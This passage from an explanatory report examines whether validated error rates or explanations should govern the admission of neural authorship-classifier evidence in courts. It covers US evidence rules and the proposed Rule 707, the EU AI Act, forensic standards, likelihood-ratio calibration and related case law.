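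Finally, the groups have to be large enough. Suppose people resist 47 per cent of wrong predictions without an explanation, and an agency wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 57 per cent. The agency needs about 390 trials with wrong predictions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Bao and colleagues had about 24 people per group, but at five such trials per person the agency would need at least 78, and more if some people are consistently more trusting than others.

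## Can measured error rates replace an explanation in court?

If the forum case goes to trial, the examiner may want to testify that a classifier matched the threat to the subcontractor. The examiner could explain the match or report how often the classifier is wrong on texts whose authors are known. Forensic scientists call the second approach validation if the test texts resemble those in the case. Most rules for such evidence call for some kind of validation, but few require an explanation of how a model reached an individual result.

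### What US judges ask of an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Under the text in force since December 2023, reproduced in RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, the side that offers an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the testimony is the product of reliable methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

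Judges decide whether a method is reliable using factors from a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Mikros lists five: whether the technique can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards exist for using it, and whether scientists in the field accept it. A neural classifier could do well on all five without explaining its matches. Anyone with enough texts by known authors can measure its error rates.

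The requirement about the facts of the case is harder to meet. A low error rate on a benchmark does not show that the classifier is reliable for a 25-word threat.

Rule 702 requires explanations from some human experts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) quotes an official note from 2000 under which a linguist who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. A 2023 note warns forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

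The committee that drafts the Federal Rules of Evidence once considered a stricter rule for forensic evidence. It would have required witnesses to prove their proficiency and accurately state what a match means, both on the basis of empirical evidence. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* explains that the committee rejected this proposal partly because it overlapped with Rule 702, and many judges would therefore probably have kept applying the older rule.

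### Rule 707 and evidence without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies. But a police officer might paste the threat and the suspect's posts into a chatbot, then tell the jury that the chatbot named the subcontractor. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a similar example and argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

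The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. According to the National Law Review, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, and the public comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

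Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, reports that it received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other critics worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need.

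They also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. A federal public defender told the committee in May that her colleagues were already seeing AI evidence of this kind. The Department of Justice called the problem anticipatory and said it would prefer to have no Rule 707.

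On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee decided not to advance the rule for the time being. The National Law Review attributes this decision to the Standing Committee, the body above it, which met on 3 and 4 June. But Furman's report shows that the Advisory Committee had already made the decision and brought the matter to the June meeting for information only.

The committee continued work on the rule, revising the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" rather than machines in general and adding a duty to notify the other side. Its members considered three ways of treating experts. The first would require an expert to establish that the system is reliable, and the second would also require an expert at trial. Under the third, which they preferred, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a judge could accept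 other proof in exceptional circumstances.

A draft note to this version states that if nobody can explain a system, courts should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Under the draft, measured error rates could therefore replace an explanation of the result, but they usually could not replace the expert.

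The note also lists what a judge should examine. The training data should represent the population in the case, and the system should have been validated in sufficiently similar circumstances. Independent evaluators and the opposing side should have access to the system, and the opposing side should receive enough information about how and why it works. A classifier trained on HIATUS data would have trouble meeting the first criterion in a British court, since very few of the recruited writers lived in the United Kingdom.

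None of this has legal force. The committee held expert panels on the rule in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers there struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Bellin proposes instead that courts treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, like statements by a person who is not in court. Judges would then admit them only under an exception.

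In the forum case, an examiner who testified about the match would come under Rule 702 whatever happens to Rule 707.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, and leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law. Its strictest general duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes law-enforcement systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence or profile people during an investigation, but it does not name authorship comparison. A classifier that compares a threat with a suspect's posts might fall under either category, but its developer could argue that it produces evidence rather than evaluating existing evidence.

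The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them and state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Besides this validation, the Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and human overseers must be able to disregard the output.

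A person has a separate right to a clear explanation of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if an authority based the decision on the system's output and it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Other laws may restrict this right. Even where it applies in full, the police might satisfy it by telling the subcontractor that they searched his home because of a classifier's match and his dispute over the invoices. They would not necessarily have to find out whether the match also depended on the invoices.

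The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency could use a classifier for that purpose without meeting any of these duties. If the police then used the same system in a criminal investigation, the Act would cover that use. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list.

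### Forensic standards

ISO 21043 is an international standard for the forensic process, from collecting items to reporting on them. The parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. Examiners who follow it weigh their findings against competing propositions, such as "the suspect wrote the threat" and "another member of the forum wrote it". The standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accrediting body makes it binding.

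In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. Under the code, laboratories must validate a method for its intended use before they apply it to casework. The code binds only the forensic activities that it lists as subject to it. A breach does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account.

| Rule or standard | Validation | Explanation | Status |
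|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 and *Daubert* | error rate is one factor, and the method must suit the case | required of experts who rely mainly on experience | in force in US federal courts |
| Rule 707, revised draft | can make up for a system that nobody can explain | an expert ordinarily explains how the system works | under study |
| EU AI Act | suppliers test accuracy and state it | users can interpret the output, and people affected can ask about its role | high-risk duties from December 2027 |
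| ISO 21043 | expected of methods | concerns the examiner's reasoning | voluntary |
| UK regulator's code | required before casework | concerns the examiner's reasoning | statutory for listed activities |

### Nine right hits among 109

A court also needs to know how much a match is worth, and a likelihood ratio expresses this. Suppose a classifier accepts 90 per cent of texts by the right author and 1 per cent of texts by other people. The likelihood ratio of a match is then

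LR = *P*(match | same author) / *P*(match | different authors) = 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

Suppose an analyst uses this classifier to search 10,000 documents, ten of which are by the author. It finds about nine of the ten, but it also wrongly attributes 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100 documents, to the author. Only about nine of the 109 hits, or 8 per cent, are correct.

The two figures are consistent because the likelihood ratio only describes how much a match should change the odds:

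odds after the match = odds before the match × LR

Before the search, the odds that the author had written any one document were 10 to 9,990, or about 0.001. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 0.09, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

The same match makes a suspect's authorship much more probable if other evidence has already reduced the number of suspects. If only five subcontractors had a motive and each was equally likely to have written the threat, the odds against any one of them were 4 to 1. The match multiplies the odds by 90, to 22.5 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 96 per cent. Examiners should therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. They can correctly say "the match is 90 times more probable if he wrote the threat than if someone else did", but "he is 90 times more likely to have written it than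 not" is wrong unless the odds were even beforehand.

The starting odds depend on how the police came to suspect the subcontractor. If they found him by searching 10,000 accounts, they cannot treat the match as support for a suspicion they already had.

The likelihood ratio of 90 also depends on who the other people are. If the developers measured the 1 per cent on pairs of strangers writing about different things, it may not apply to five people who are all owed money by the same firm. Suppose the classifier accepts 10 per cent of different-author pairs when both texts concern unpaid bills. The likelihood ratio then falls to 9, the odds to 9/4, and the probability from 96 to 69 per cent. A spurious signal, here the shared topic, can therefore make a properly calculated likelihood ratio misleading.

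### From a similarity score to a likelihood ratio

A match at a threshold covers both strong and weak scores. In the invented test at the start of the report, the classifier accepted 750 of 1,000 same-author pairs and 30 of 1,000 different-author pairs at a threshold of 0.80, so a match had an average likelihood ratio of 25. At a threshold of 0.90, it accepted 500 and 5. The other 250 same-author pairs and 25 different-author pairs scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so the likelihood ratio is 10 in that range and 100 above it. The subcontractor scored 0.83, so an examiner who reported the average for all matches would overstate the evidence by a factor of 2.5.

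Instead of sorting scores into ranges, examiners usually fit a smooth curve to many pairs with known authors. A common choice is

log LR = *a* + *b* × score,

where software chooses *a* and *b* to fit those pairs. This step is called calibration. In a well-calibrated system, a likelihood ratio of 10 turns up ten times as often among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs. LambdaG's inflated raw scores need such a correction before anyone can use them as evidence.

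To measure how good the results are, researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

*C* = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always returns a likelihood ratio of 1, and so gives no information, scores 1. Better systems score closer to 0, while a badly calibrated one can score above 1. The measure penalises confident mistakes most. A different-author pair given a likelihood ratio of 10 counts as 3.5 in the average, and one given a ratio of 1,000 counts as 10. Error rates at a single threshold would count the two mistakes equally.

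A system's calibration is only as reliable as the text pairs used for it. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) simulated cases in which the disputed and known texts were on different topics. The researchers calibrated and tested one system on pairs with the same topic mismatch, and another on pairs chosen without regard to it. They concluded that ignoring the conditions of the case could mislead a court.

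English judges have objected to likelihood ratios that lack good data. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, the Court of Appeal criticised an examiner for using a formula to evaluate a shoe mark without sufficiently reliable figures on how common such shoes were. An examiner who assigned a likelihood ratio to "whilst" without knowing how many forum members use it would invite the same criticism.

### Why some scientists put validation first

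The best-known argument for relying on error rates predates neural authorship evidence. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, reviewed methods such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison. It concluded that only tests on samples with known answers can establish whether such a method works, and that an examiner's experience and good professional practice cannot replace those tests.

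PCAST recommended testing examiners as black boxes, by giving them many samples and counting their mistakes. It wanted courts to hear the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate, which was one false match in 306 comparisons in one fingerprint study and one in 18 in another. As with a neural classifier, nobody can fully explain how an examiner recognises a fingerprint. Researchers can test a classifier in the same way, with far more samples.

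Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to voice recordings in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*. Voice comparison is a useful precedent because many of its systems also turn each sample into a neural embedding and compare the embeddings. Morrison and colleagues ask examiners to calibrate and validate a system under conditions like those of the case, including the quality and length of the recordings and the relevant population of speakers. The court can then consider whether the test conditions were close enough to the case and whether the system performed well enough. Examiners do not have to say which sounds produced a given score.

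### Why Garrett and Rudin want interpretable systems

Cynthia Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett reject this position for criminal cases. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), they argue that defendants should have a right to "glass box" systems, whose workings people can follow, and that the government should bear a heavy burden to justify using an opaque one. They deny that this would reduce accuracy, as Rudin does for high-stakes decisions in general.

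A defendant needs to know whether the system made a mistake about him, and he cannot learn that from an average error rate. The subcontractor might know that his brother wrote three of the forty posts, or that he copied a paragraph from the firm's letter. If he can see that those passages produced most of the score, he can show the court why the match is wrong. Even a very low false accept rate would not reveal either problem, because the classifier may have worked as it did in the tests but received the wrong texts.

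Supporters of validation can reply that he does not need a readable model for this, because his lawyer could remove the three posts and run the comparison again. They can also point to the experiments in which explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Even a clear list of shared features does not show a jury how common those features are.

Garrett and Rudin's side also has a strong answer, which is that validating a system under the conditions of a case requires someone to decide which conditions matter, and that depends on what the system responds to. A tester would probably match the test texts to the case by length, topic and date. Few people would think of apostrophes, yet Wegmann and colleagues' model grouped posts by the kind of apostrophe they contained. If the threat and the suspect's posts came from the same type of phone, the test should have included pairs of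 texts written by different authors on that type of phone, but a tester who did not know about the apostrophes would have no reason to include such pairs.

This answer is stronger for neural authorship classifiers than for many other forensic methods, because their training reinforces any feature that separates the available authors. It supports inspecting the system or testing it with controlled edits before designing the validation, but it does not show that a readable system needs no validation.

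### A dictated threat

The two positions lead to different advice when a case differs from the validation data. Suppose the threat is 25 words long and its author dictated it to a phone, which added the capitals and punctuation, but the developers validated the classifier on typed posts of about 200 words.

The published error rates now say very little about the case. An examiner who followed Morrison and colleagues would run a new test, perhaps by asking volunteers to dictate angry messages about money and comparing these with their typed posts. Suppose this yields 40 independent different-author pairs, and the classifier accepts none of them. The upper 95 per cent bound on the false accept rate is

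1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

If the classifier accepts 60 per cent of the same-author pairs, the likelihood ratio of a match could be as low as 0.60/0.072, or about 8, even before allowing for uncertainty about the 60 per cent. That is far below the 90 in the earlier example. Volunteers who pretend to be angry also may not write like angry people. The examiner might reasonably decline to give a likelihood ratio.

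A readable system could expose the problem at once. If LambdaG's highest-scoring tokens were commas and full stops, the defence could object that the phone had inserted them, and nobody would need a database to understand the objection. But if the highest-scoring tokens were in "on account of" and "whilst", the explanation would look sound, although nobody would know how often two people share such phrases in dictated messages. LambdaG's coloured tokens are also just as easy to read when unsuitable reference texts have made the method much less accurate.

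An explanation can therefore be enough to reject a match in such a case, but it cannot establish how strong a match is. Because the prosecution wants the court to rely on the match, it should have to supply the relevant error rates. The defence needs access to the system to look for faults that the error rates do not capture.

Access may be hard to get. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that many of the most capable forensic tools are proprietary and their makers are reluctant to reveal their methods. It predicts that a hearing under Rule 707 will require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data. The developer of a general language model may also replace it before the case comes to trial. Error rates for one version may not apply to the next, and the defence may no longer be able to repeat the comparison.

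### The nearest court decisions

No court appears to have ruled in a reported decision on whether a neural classifier's or language model's judgement of authorship is admissible. The closest rulings concern human authorship experts, other uses of AI, and DNA software.

In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey considered an FBI agent's comparison of anonymous letters with a defendant's known writing. The judge let the agent describe similarities between the texts, which the jury could check for itself. The agent could not testify that the defendant was the author, because the method had no known error rate and no recognised standards. A classifier's score, by contrast, gives a conclusion without showing the features behind it. The ruling would still not bar a well-validated classifier, because the judge's main objection was the lack of validation.

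Two state courts have since considered AI under an older test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a method. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington court excluded a phone video that a defence expert had enhanced with AI, partly because the process was opaque and forensic video analysts did not accept it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered an expert who had used Microsoft Copilot to check a financial calculation. He could not recall his prompts or explain how the program reached its answers. The judge entered a simple calculation into Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance so that a judge can rule on its admissibility. Neither case involved a system with measured error rates for the task, so the cases do not show how a court would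 treat one.

Courts are more familiar with DNA software than with text classifiers. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate likelihood ratios for samples that mix several people's DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court applied the *Daubert* standard to STRmix, reviewing its testing, error rates, peer review and acceptance among scientists, and held that the trial judge should have admitted its result. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the defence had not seen its source code.

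In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court instead ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to TrueAllele's source code under protective conditions. Independent experts could then check the program before a judge ruled on its reliability.

The DNA cases favour validation, but authorship evidence differs from DNA evidence. Scientists have an established account of how people inherit DNA and good data on how common its variants are, but nobody has comparable data on writing habits. A DNA program's code also sets out the statistical model that experts want to check, whereas a neural classifier's code mostly describes arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and what the classifier has learned is in those numbers. To give the subcontractor's lawyer the same opportunity as the defence in *Pickett*, a court would have to order access to the trained network and to enough comparable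 texts to test it.
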